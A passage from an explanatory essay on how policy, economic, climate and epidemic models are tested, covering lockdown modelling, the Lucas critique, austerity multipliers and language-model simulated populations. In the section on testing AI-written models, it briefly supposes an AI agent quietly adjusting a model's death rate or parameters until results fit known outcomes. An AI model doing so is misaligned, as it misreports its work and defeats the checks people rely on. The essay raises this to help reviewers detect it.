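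Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, went further, according to *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026). They argued that nobody can test the model's assumptions about how the public would have reacted to earlier restrictions. This is a real weakness, because 9 March was only four days after England's first recorded COVID-19 death, and people might have taken the advice less seriously then. They also said the modelling had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but the study by Knock and colleagues had.

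The strongest evidence against the model is the timing of the peak in infections. Wood and colleagues worked backwards from daily deaths, using the spread of times between infection and death, which has a median of about 23 days, and found that new infections in England were already falling before the lockdown on 23 March. Symptom start dates from a survey of a random sample of people with antibodies gave a slightly earlier peak. In the Imperial model, infections rose until the eve of lockdown. But the model's transmission rate could change course only at chosen policy dates. When two of the critics refitted the model with a more flexible curve, infections peaked before lockdown. They also changed several other inputs and the fitting method, so the refit doesn't isolate the effect of the curve.

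If infections were falling before 23 March, the legal order did not turn the first wave around, though it may have made infections fall faster. Acting earlier could still have saved many lives, because the model moved the voluntary measures earlier too. Whether the government could have done the same depends on why people had cut their contacts. If they were following official advice, the government could have given it a week sooner, but if they were reacting to rising deaths, it could not have made them react earlier. The total also stops at 1 July, and Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions also came sooner.

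### The 2001 cull

British modellers had been through a similar argument two decades earlier. Ferguson was among the scientists who advised the government during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. The models supported killing livestock on infected farms within 24 hours and on neighbouring farms within 48 hours. More than six million animals were killed, about four million to control the disease and most of the others because movement bans had left them without food or space.

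The epidemic ended, and supporters credited the policy. Veterinary critics replied that cases had peaked at about the time the neighbouring-farm cull began, too early for the cull to have caused the decline, and that the movement ban and faster slaughter on infected farms could explain it. Many of the animals on neighbouring farms were never infected. Because several measures overlapped and there was no comparable outbreak without the cull, nobody could tell from the falling case numbers how much killing had been necessary.

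### Re-scoring old climate projections

Climate scientists have a partial solution. A projection of global warming can be wrong because the model gets the physics wrong or because the modellers misjudged future emissions. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) separates these two sources of error in 17 projections published since 1970. It does this using forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by outside influences such as greenhouse gases, measured in watts per square metre.

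The researchers compared how much warming came with each unit of forcing, in the model and in reality. For a temperature change $\Delta T$ and a change in human-caused forcing $\Delta F$, they calculated

$$\text{implied transient climate response} = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.5 units of extra forcing, but forcing rose by only 1 unit and the world warmed by 0.6°C. The model was 50% too hot. Yet both ratios are 0.6, giving a response of 2.2°C, so the physics was fine and the emissions guess was wrong.

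Judged on temperature alone, ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. After the adjustment for forcing, 14 were. The second test is somewhat more forgiving because past forcing is itself uncertain, which widens the range that counts as consistent. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than assuming no change:

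| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill after adjusting for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, high emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, low emissions | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

James Hansen's middle scenario, which his team thought the most plausible, featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress. It overestimated later warming by about 54%. Forcing in the scenario grew 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because of methane and refrigerant-type gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 to correct for this leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty.

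The adjustment didn't improve the average score, because it also exposed projections that had been right by luck. John Mitchell's 1970 projection matched the temperature record closely because two errors cancelled. His model warmed too much for each unit of forcing; like several others of its time, it left out the heat that the deep ocean takes up. Its forcing was also too low, because carbon dioxide was the only influence it included.

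The method works because global temperature responds roughly linearly to slowly rising forcing. It fails when the assumed conditions differ too much from the real ones, as in Hansen's low-emissions scenario, where forcing stopped rising after 2000 and the relationship was no longer linear. Epidemics don't respond linearly to contact rates, because small differences compound, so epidemic modellers must rerun the whole model with the contact rates that occurred.

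### The highest emissions scenario

Re-scoring tests how a model responds to emissions, but it doesn't test whether the assumed emissions were reasonable, which is what the argument over a scenario called RCP8.5 is about. Scientists developed RCP8.5 in the early 2010s as one of four standard pathways for climate models. It assumed very high emissions, with coal use growing about fivefold by 2100. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain that it stood at around the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy. Many researchers nevertheless called it "business as usual", which implied that it was the likely outcome if governments did nothing.

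Emissions roughly tracked RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and then flattened. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues judged in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, had become implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. The highest of the new CMIP7 scenarios leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5, according to Hausfather (2026) in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*.

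President Trump called the old projections "wrong". McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) reply in *Factcheck* that scenarios are not predictions. That is correct, but it doesn't excuse researchers who presented a scenario as the expected path. Pielke (2026), a long-standing critic, stresses in *The Retreat Continues* that the retired scenarios had served as official reference cases in research and policy for 15 years. A study of flood damage under RCP8.5 could have had perfect physics and still misled a city that took it as a forecast.

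Current policies point to about 1.7°C less warming by 2100 than RCP8.5, the old high scenario. Governments heeding the warning probably explains only part of that difference. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that policy and technology account for about 0.7°C, the gap between current policies and the average scenario without climate policy, which led to about 3.5°C. The rest is there because RCP8.5 was never the likely path. They accept that nobody can know where emissions would have gone without climate policy. The new scenarios also rest on judgement. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility subjective and assign no probabilities.

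### Testing an AI-written model

People can still test a projection whose main condition never came true, but each available test needs some adjustment when an AI agent wrote the model.

The first option is to check the model's intermediate predictions. A model that projects hospital deaths also implies how many people have antibodies, how old the patients are and how fast cases grow at the start. Checking these predictions matters when an agent selected the model because it matched hospital admissions. A thousand admissions could come from 25,000 infections, of which 4% need a bed, or from 50,000, of which 2% do. An antibody survey would show which is closer to the truth. The agent should record the intermediate predictions with its projection before the survey results arrive. Otherwise, it could adjust the model to fit them.

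Natural experiments compare places or periods that had different policies for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Real cases seldom meet that standard. Wood and colleagues reconstructed infections in ten European countries and found that the start of the decline coincided with a full lockdown in only two cases, Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. This suggests that infections could often fall without a lockdown, but governments chose when to impose lockdowns, and countries differ in other ways. If an AI agent writes the simulation, its language model was probably trained on accounts of what happened in Sweden, so the agent could choose parameters that reproduce the Swedish death toll without representing how Swedes behaved. A fairer test would have the agent finish the program using data from other countries. People would then run it for places whose outcomes are less well known, changing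 only local inputs such as population and the measures in force.

The closest equivalent to the climate method is to re-run the model with the conditions that occurred. In the small city, $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 5$ gave the same early growth. Suppose the council planned to halve contacts, but a survey finds that they fell by only 40%. When both versions are re-run with a 40% cut, infections grow by 2% a day in the first and shrink by 2% a day in the second. The council could then use case counts to tell which version was wrong, even though contacts were never halved.

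An agent can easily rerun a model with the conditions that actually occurred. In the Epydemix framework, this would mean changing a line or two in a saved configuration file. The person checking the model must make sure that nothing else changes, because an agent told to update the model might also adjust the death rate until the results fit. The contact figures must also come from somewhere other than the outcomes being tested. If the agent infers contacts from deaths and then tests the model against the same deaths, the model will pass whatever its faults. Climate scientists could re-score Hansen's projections because their estimates of forcing did not depend on the temperature record. A government that wants the same test for an epidemic model has to start surveying contacts before its policy takes effect.

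## When a policy takes the world outside the model's past data

The tests described so far all compare a model with past events. A new policy can change the behaviour that produced those events, and a model that fitted them well may then give the wrong answer.

### The Lucas critique

In the 1960s many economists believed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions for years. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the models behind this belief could forecast well and still provide no useful information about which policy to choose.

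Suppose inflation in a country has stayed close to 2% for twenty years, and unemployment has been half a point lower for each extra point of inflation. A model fitted to these data gives

$$u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - 2)$$

where $u$ is unemployment and $\pi$ is inflation, both in per cent. The government asks what would happen if it raised inflation from 2% to 6%, and the model answers that unemployment would fall from 5% to 3%.

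In Lucas's account, inflation affects output because a firm sees the price of its own product before it knows what is happening to prices in general. If the price rises by more than the firm expected, the firm concludes that demand for its product has probably grown, and it expands. Unemployment therefore depends on the difference between actual inflation and expected inflation, $\pi^e$:

$$u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e)$$

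For twenty years people expected 2% inflation, so the two equations gave the same results and no one could distinguish them using data from the period. When inflation first rises to 6%, people still expect 2%, and unemployment falls to 3% as the model predicted. Once they expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%, but inflation is still 6%, three times its earlier rate. If people always expect last year's rate, the government can hold unemployment at 3% only by raising inflation to 10% the next year and 14% the year after.

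The 0.5 can change too. A firm attributes a share $\theta$ of any surprise in its price to demand for its own product, where

$$\theta = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is how much individual prices vary around the general price level, and $\sigma^2$ is how much the general level varies around what people expected. With $\tau^2 = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, firms attribute 80% of a surprise to their own market. If a government relies on surprises and its erratic policy raises $\sigma^2$ to 12, firms attribute only 25% to their own market, and the 0.5 falls to about 0.16, so each surprise has less effect.

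A rolling test on the twenty years of data would not reveal any of this. Lucas accepted that the large models of the time forecast well over short periods, partly because forecasters kept adjusting the equations to match recent errors. But forecasters can't learn from these adjustments how an equation will change under a new policy.

Lucas also considered tax credits for investment. Earlier researchers had estimated the effect of a credit by assuming that firms thought it was permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end have a reason to invest before it does. Lucas calculated that a credit available about one year in six could, while in effect, raise investment 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. Both calculations use the same size of credit and differ only in what firms believe about its future.

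He thought a modeller could still work out how people would respond to a new policy if the government announced it as a rule and people understood it. If the government changed course without explanation, people would learn what it was doing slowly and unevenly, and their response would be unpredictable.

### Models built from preferences

One early response kept the existing models and changed only how they represented the public's expectations. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* did this with two American models, so that the simulated public anticipated the effects of a new money-supply policy.

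A more ambitious response was to rebuild the models from people's decisions. In a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the modeller specifies what households want, what firms can produce and what rule the central bank follows. The computer works out how people who understood that rule would spend, work and set prices. If the bank changes its rule, the modeller solves the model again, and behaviour changes while underlying features, such as how patient households are, stay the same. The results can still be wrong if something the modeller holds fixed would change with the policy. Many DSGE models, for example, fix the share of firms that change their prices each quarter, although more firms change prices when inflation is high.

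Many central banks had DSGE models by 2008, but the models gave little warning of the financial crisis. The economist Robert Solow complained to a US congressional committee in 2010 that the models treated an economy like one far-sighted person. The standard versions also had no banks that could fail. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt replied in *On DSGE Models* (2018) that modellers had left finance out because it had played little part in most postwar American recessions, and that economists of every kind had missed the growing risks outside ordinary banks.

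Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide offered a more specific defence in *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* (2015). They took a type of DSGE model that predated the crisis and included financial stress, and estimated it with data up to the third quarter of 2008. Given the jump in financial stress at the end of that year, the model predicted a deep recession with only a modest fall in inflation, which is what followed. This is good evidence that DSGE models can represent a financial crisis. However, the researchers chose the type of model with hindsight, and the prediction depended on data showing the jump in stress, so the model could not have been used to warn a central bank in 2006.

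### Austerity after 2010

An old relation can break down even when people don't anticipate a policy. In 2010 governments across Europe announced large budget cuts, and growth then fell short of forecasts. Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, asked whether forecasters had underestimated the fiscal multiplier, the fall in national output for each euro of spending cuts or tax rises. Both worked at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had made many of the forecasts.

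Forecasters rarely state a multiplier, so Blanchard and Leigh looked for signs of a wrong one. They took the IMF's April 2010 forecasts for 26 European economies and fitted the equation

$$\text{growth forecast error} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{planned budget cuts}$$

The error is actual growth over 2010 and 2011 minus forecast growth, and the cuts are measured as a percentage of output. If the forecasters had used the right multiplier, the planned cuts would not predict the errors and $\beta$ would be about zero, but it was −1.1. A country that planned cuts worth 3% of output therefore did about three points worse, relative to its forecast, than a country that planned none.

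| Forecasts tested | $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| 26 European economies, 2010–11 | −1.10 |
| Same, without Germany and Greece | −0.78 |
| Same, without the five countries in IMF programmes | −0.81 |
| 14 emerging economies outside Europe, 2010–11 | 0.01 |
| Forecasts from the decade before the crisis | −0.08 |

Blanchard and Leigh thought the forecasters had probably assumed a multiplier of about 0.5, in line with studies of earlier decades. Adding the error of 1.1 gives 1.6, though they said only that the true figure was substantially above 1 early in the crisis. A central bank can normally soften the effect of budget cuts by lowering interest rates, but in 2010 rates were already close to zero. Many households and firms also had trouble borrowing. The last row of the table shows that the same test found nothing wrong in the pre-crisis record, so that record could reveal little about the problem.

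The most damaging objection concerns the 0.5 multiplier. The European Commission published two forecasts for many countries, one with extra budget cuts and one without, so Górnicka, Kamps and colleagues (2018), in *What did forecasters learn during the European sovereign debt crisis*, could calculate the multiplier its forecasters used. It averaged about a quarter in 2009–11 and about two-thirds in 2012–15. As Blanchard and Leigh suspected, the forecasters were too optimistic at first and then learned, but they started with such a low multiplier that the true one, though higher, was still below 1.

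Gros, Liscai and Shamsfakhr (2022), in *Planned Fiscal Consolidation and Under-Estimated Multipliers*, object that governments often don't carry out their plans. In the euro area, the changes planned in early 2009 explained only 3% of the variation in what governments did by 2010. This weakens Blanchard and Leigh's result for forecasts made in 2009 more than their headline result, which uses forecasts made in 2010. For the 2010 forecasts, they had found that each point of planned cuts went with about 1.06 points of actual cuts. Gros and colleagues also suggest that governments with ambitious plans may tend to fall short of them. Growth would then hold up better in those countries than the plans implied, and the regression would understate the forecasters' mistake. Using Commission forecasts for 2004 to 2019, Gros and colleagues estimate that multipliers were larger than assumed mainly in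 2011, and they never put the true multiplier above 1.

Other critics blamed the euro crisis. Research from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, found that the result depended on including Greece, according to an update of the estimates on VoxEU. In that account, forecasters went wrong mainly by expecting government borrowing costs to fall. The European Commission adjusted for borrowing costs in its own analysis. NIESR, a British economic research institute, called this an elementary mistake, because borrowing costs are partly a result of growth. If budget cuts weaken an economy and investors then demand higher interest, adjusting for borrowing costs leaves some of the harm from the cuts out of the estimate. Blanchard and Leigh made the adjustment anyway, using the cost of insuring against default, and $\beta$ was still −0.84.

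We can therefore be fairly confident that forecasters underestimated the effect of austerity, but much less confident that each euro of cuts reduced output by more than a euro. The test deserves wider use. Any government that keeps its old forecasts can check whether the errors correlate with the policies it chose, and it can do this for models written by people or by AI.

### The Bank of England and the return of inflation

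British inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the Bank of England's mid-2021 forecast. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), found that other central banks' forecasts had deteriorated about as much, and that unusually large errors were probably inevitable. It also found outdated software and significant shortcomings in COMPASS, the Bank's central DSGE model. Staff built each forecast by making small changes to the last one and used their judgement to compensate for problems in the models, both of which could hide a change in how the economy worked.

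Bernanke recommended that the Bank replace or thoroughly revamp COMPASS, and publish alternative scenarios. He also wanted its models to stop assuming that long-term inflation expectations are always "anchored", meaning that people keep expecting inflation to return to the target. In the fitted-curve example, this means leaving $\pi^e$ at 2 whatever inflation does. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* argues that the Bank had put too much faith in anchoring. It also says the Bank had dismissed as irrelevant a request to test its model on data from the 1970s. Britain had no inflation target then, so the test would be harsh, but a DSGE model is supposed to work out how people behave under a different policy rule, which is a reason to run the test.

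The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), published in response to one of Bernanke's recommendations, re-ran the 2021 models with the actual energy prices. Energy accounted for about half of the error at the peak, and other global factors for most of the rest. Neither could fully explain why inflation then stayed high. The Bank's forecasts for wages and inflation were repeatedly too low after 2022, perhaps in part because firms and workers had changed how they set prices and pay. The report also compared the published forecasts with several alternatives, including COMPASS run mechanically, and found that none would have done better over the past decade.

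Staff have since improved how COMPASS handles energy. The role of the published forecast has also changed. It used to represent the committee's best collective judgement, and is now a baseline that a majority considers reasonable. In April 2026, with conflict in the Middle East making energy prices highly uncertain, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios and, for the first time since May 2020, gave no central forecast. Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, defends the central forecast in *Central reservations*. He argues that every scenario departs from some baseline, so a bad baseline undermines them all. The Bank's July report included a central projection again, alongside scenarios. Work on rebuilding the models is less advanced, and in June Taylor was still calling for a version of COMPASS that better accounts for the labour market.

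### Climate emulators in a warmer world

A relation learned from today's climate can fail in a warmer one, even though the atmosphere, unlike people, doesn't form expectations. This matters for machine-learned emulators, which imitate all or part of a slow climate model with much less computation.

O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using Machine Learning to Parameterize Moist Convection*, trained an emulator, a program that imitates part of a larger model, to reproduce how a climate model handles rising moist air. When they trained it only on a climate like the present one, it could not reproduce the change to a warmer climate. It succeeded when they trained it on both climates, and also when they trained it on the warm one alone, because regions outside the tropics in a warm climate have conditions like those in the tropics of a cooler one. An emulator can therefore work in a climate it was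 not trained on if the local conditions appear somewhere in its training data.

Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) trained an emulator called ACE2-SOM on simulations with several levels of carbon dioxide. It accurately reproduced the settled climate at a level that was within the range of its training data but not included in it. When the researchers quadrupled carbon dioxide abruptly, the emulator reached the hotter climate far too quickly and violated conservation of energy. It had not learned how the climate changes between settled states, which a government planning for the next twenty years needs to know.

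*Climate-invariant machine learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial remedy. Warm air holds more water, so absolute humidity in a hotter climate soon exceeds anything in the training data, whereas relative humidity stays in a familiar range. Programs given relative humidity and other similarly rescaled inputs kept more of their accuracy in unfamiliar climates. Replacing inflation with surprise inflation in Lucas's example has the same purpose. Climate researchers can also check the emulator against a physics-based model of the warmer world, but nobody has an equivalent model of how people will behave.

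### Language models inside an epidemic model

Language models might supply the missing behaviour. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, tested this on COVID-19 in France with a system called GABLE. For each simulated week, the system works as follows:

1. A language model receives a real person's diary from before the pandemic, listing everyone the person met on one weekday, with their ages and the settings. It also receives the current restrictions and epidemic figures.
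2. The language model decides which of those contacts the person would keep.
3. GABLE combines the decisions into a contact matrix, a table of how many people in each age group a person of a given age meets in a day.
4. A conventional epidemic model uses the matrix to simulate infections and hospital admissions. When GABLE is forecasting, the projected admissions go into the next week's prompt.

Before the pandemic, people had 12.7 contacts a day on average. For the first lockdown, the three language models tested gave estimates of 3.2 to 3.7, close to the 3.4 that other researchers inferred from data on people's movements.

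The fit to total hospital admissions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers scaled each matrix up or down over time to match those admissions. With this scaling, even the pre-pandemic contacts came within about 2% of the total. For a fairer test, the researchers left patients' ages out of the fitting. The pre-pandemic matrix put adult admissions 24% too high and those of over-65s 10% too low. With GPT-4o mini, the estimates were 10% too high and 3% too low. The matrices based on movement data did at least as well for these two groups.

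For the forecasts, the team used GPT-4o mini and started from 13 successive weeks in autumn 2020, looking up to four weeks ahead. These are the weighted interval scores (lower is better):

| Source of forecast | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Contacts from the language model | 1,298 |
| Contacts from movement data | 2,443 |
| Three statistical methods | 3,047 to 4,148 |

GABLE's advantage came from the longer forecasts. One week ahead, it scored 782 and the best statistical method scored 781. The version based on movement data was also at a disadvantage because future movements are unknown, so it used the latest contact matrix for all four weeks. GABLE let people react as the projected epidemic grew. A crude rule that raises caution as reported cases rise, like the one in the small city, would do that too, but Mao and colleagues did not include one in the comparison. Without it, nobody can tell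 how much of the gain came from the language model and how much from simply letting behaviour change.

GABLE's worst errors came when France tightened its restrictions. By the fourth week, its forecasts of contacts in those cases were on average 50% higher than its own later reconstruction. These errors arose because the forecasts assumed that policy would stay the same, not because of the language model. When the researchers supplied the policies that France went on to adopt, the average error in admissions grew from 2.8% after one week to 21.7% after four. This second result is more relevant to a government, because it knows what policies it is planning.

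The team then simulated policies that France did not adopt. Keeping the measures of late October instead of imposing the second lockdown led to 46% more admissions over four weeks. Closing schools before the lockdown was relaxed and delaying the relaxation by a week had the same average score on a standard index of strictness, but in GABLE the first cut contacts by 16% and the second by 3%. A model driven by the index alone would have treated them as the same policy. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether the French would have behaved this way.

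The researchers also tried to stop the language models from using training data about the pandemic by hiding the dates and describing the disease only as a feverish respiratory infection. Removing more clues or naming the pandemic made little difference. The models may not have been relying on that training data, or they may have identified COVID-19 every time.

### Can simulated people reason about a new policy?

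Lucas objected to models in which people kept their old habits under new rules. A language model appears to avoid this, because it can take the new rules as input. A simulated firm may bring its investment forward if told that a tax credit ends in December, and wait if told that the credit is permanent. Modellers don't have to write an equation for either response or assume, as DSGE models usually do, that firms understand the whole economy. The model has also learned from accounts of thousands of policies, which might give it something more general than a relation between two statistics. GABLE's distinction between closing schools and delaying the relaxation is a modest example.

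But a language model is itself fitted to text that people wrote under past policies, and what it learned may not hold under the next one. It can also give sensible answers from memory. Economics textbooks explain that people come to expect 6% inflation, so a simulated worker may say so whether or not real workers would work it out. Passing Lucas's own example is therefore almost no evidence that the simulation can predict how people will respond to a new policy.

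The simulation may also be wrong about how long the fall in unemployment lasts. It might last six months or five years, depending on how soon people notice rising prices and how long their wage contracts run. A simulated worker notices whatever is in the prompt, so a modeller who includes the inflation rate every month is assuming a well-informed public. The workers' answers also have to be consistent with each other, since the pay rise one worker can get depends on what firms and other workers do. A DSGE model enforces this consistency, but separate language-model answers may lack it.

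The case against shows that reasoning in words doesn't guarantee a correct response, but it doesn't show that the response will be wrong. To test this, researchers need policy changes that the language model cannot have read about, and whose outcomes depend on whether people keep their old habits or adapt. Before each policy took effect, they would register forecasts from a relation fitted to past data, a model with explicit expectations, a simple hand-written rule and the language-model population. In the inflation example, the fitted relation would predict that unemployment stays at 3%, and the model with expectations would predict that it returns to 5%. The simulated people would have to produce a year-by-year path for unemployment, along with the inflation they expected at each point. Researchers could check those expectations against household surveys, in case the unemployment figures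 were right for the wrong reason.

Countries seldom triple their inflation rate, so smaller policies would have to supply most of the test cases. Some towns might offer a home-insulation grant for one year while others offered it permanently, a small-scale version of Lucas's tax credit. The fitted relation would predict the same take-up in both groups. A language model that accounted for the difference should predict a rush in the towns with the one-year grant and get its size about right. The researchers should also include some schemes unlike anything in the training text. If the language model beat the simpler methods only on familiar kinds of policy, it would probably be drawing on past cases, and a government could not rely on it for a policy that nobody had tried.

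## Whether simulated people behave like real ones

Researchers have mostly tested language-model populations by comparing their answers in surveys and experiments with real people's answers to the same questions. These tests are a reasonable minimum, because a simulation that gets people's present opinions wrong is unlikely to predict how they would respond to a new policy.

### How to build a simulated population

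The simplest method is to describe a person to a language model and ask it to answer a multiple-choice survey question as that person would. The person might be a 62-year-old woman who left school at 16, lives in a small town and votes Conservative. The researcher repeats this with thousands of descriptions, in proportions that match the census, and counts the answers as a pollster would. Bisbee's *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, an early test of this method, gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo such descriptions and asked how each person felt about various social and political groups. The results changed with the wording of the prompt, and also over three months.

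A digital twin is a more detailed simulation of one real person. Its prompt contains that person's earlier survey answers, an interview transcript, or both. Researchers can compare a twin's answers one by one with the real person's, which they can't do with an invented person.

*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that even when a simulated population matches the census, an estimate will still be biased if simulated people of a given sex, age and region answer differently from the real people they represent.

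### The Stanford twins

A team led from Stanford University built the best-known twins. It recruited 1,052 people representative of the US population by age, gender, race, region, education and political ideology. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) describes the method. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for two hours about their life story and their views on social issues, and asked follow-up questions. To question a twin, the researchers put that person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate them.

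The real participants also completed the core of the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour), a personality test, five economic games and five social science experiments. The twins then did the same. On the General Social Survey, the twins were 85% as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers two weeks later:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the twin matches}}{\text{share of their own answers that the person repeats}}$$

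Suppose a person answers 100 questions and, two weeks later, gives the same answer to 80 of them. A twin that matches 68 of the person's answers scores 68/80, or 85%. The adjustment is reasonable, because a twin shouldn't be expected to predict a person's answers better than the person's own earlier answers do. But readers can easily mistake the score for the share of answers the twin gets right, which is 68%.

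The score also needs a simple baseline for comparison. If 70% of people choose the most popular answer to a typical question, a program that always chose that answer would score 70/80, or 88%, without any information about individuals.

Other twins have similar scores. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites a public dataset for building twins of about 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. The twins matched about 72% of these people's answers, or 88% after normalisation. The paper warns that the evidence is narrow and that some of the test questions may have been in the language models' training data.

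Kinzinger (2026) built simulated twins of people in a large German household survey. The best version got 78.8% of answers right, but the highest correlation between simulated and real answers was only 0.59. This can happen when most people give the same answer, because a twin that also gives it will usually be right, even if it can't predict who would answer differently. Letting the language model reason before it answered raised the correlation but not the accuracy.

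### What pollsters found

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

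Both faults could arise if the language model gives each twin the most likely answer for its group. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. All the twins in the first group would then support it and none in the second would, turning a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap. Asking the model what percentage of each group would support the policy avoids this problem, though the percentage may still be wrong.

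Gallup, another American pollster, is more hopeful. It is working with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers who pioneered the method. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025. Gallup found the distribution of simulated answers "close enough" to the real one to justify further research, particularly on topics covered in the interviews. The announcement gives no error figures, so outsiders can't tell how closely the two distributions match.

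Gallup says it will not use simulated answers in its published population estimates. It plans to measure how accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics, and how quickly it falls as the world changes. Both tests matter for policy, because a government may ask about a new measure that did not exist when people were interviewed. Gallup calls its validation independent, but it is also developing new sets of twins with Simile. Simile has a large financial stake in the results, having raised money at a valuation of 2 billion dollars, according to Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*.

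Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in showing that simulated respondents are inaccurate. In its paper *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. The language model's training data presumably included many polls about Trump and few or none on the newer questions.

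Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 cut the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. If the error had come from random variation in a small sample, it should have fallen to about 2.2 points. Almost all of it must therefore have come from the language model, and a larger simulated sample would only have made the wrong answer look more precise.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares simulated polls with polling averages in 14 races. The typical error in the predicted winning margin was 8.3 points for the simulations and 6.4 for the averages. The gap is smaller than one might expect, but a state's past results are already a good guide to its next election, and governments usually want to know about questions with no such history.

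### Why a correct average is not enough

Suppose half of a town's residents are young and half are old, and the council wants to know who supports closing the main street to cars:

| | Younger residents | Older residents | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real opinion | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Stereotyped simulation | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Flattened simulation | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both simulations get the overall figure exactly right, but the first would lead the council to expect a bitter dispute between generations, and the second would hide a real difference.

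Pew's twins exaggerated group differences, whereas *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that language models made groups look too similar. The models in that study kept differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in their attitudes, especially by religion and ethnic origin. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two results. It compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, and found that the models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. A single adjustment for all topics would therefore make some errors worse.

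The models' answers for each group were also less accurate than giving every group the survey's average. The table shows how this is possible, since the stereotyped simulation is wrong by 30 points for each age group and the flattened one, which uses the average, is wrong by 10. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions they erased real differences in access to services, which a government might run a simulation to find.

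Simulated people also tend to vary too little within a group. Pew Research Center says studies have found that AI estimates understate disagreement. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that simulated answers cover a restricted range and are too consistent with one another. Real people often hold opinions that don't fit together, such as wanting both lower taxes and more spending. A simulation that leaves out such combinations may underestimate how many people would support an unusual package of policies.

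Too little variation between simulated people can change the result of an epidemic model even if the average is right. In the earlier comparison, allowing for variation between people cut the share who caught the disease from 88% to 44%. A language-model population with the right average number of contacts but too little variation would move the result back towards 88%.

Repeating the simulation won't expose these faults. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves and generated 21 simulated datasets to compare with the three samples of real people. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) explains that simulated samples could become good at reproducing each other without reproducing people equally well.

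### What people say and what they do

Even a perfect simulation of a survey would reproduce only what people say. In a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, simulated shoppers reached about 90% of the reliability of human surveys when compared with 57 surveys with 9,300 respondents. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the study measured how willing people said they were to buy a product and never checked what they bought.

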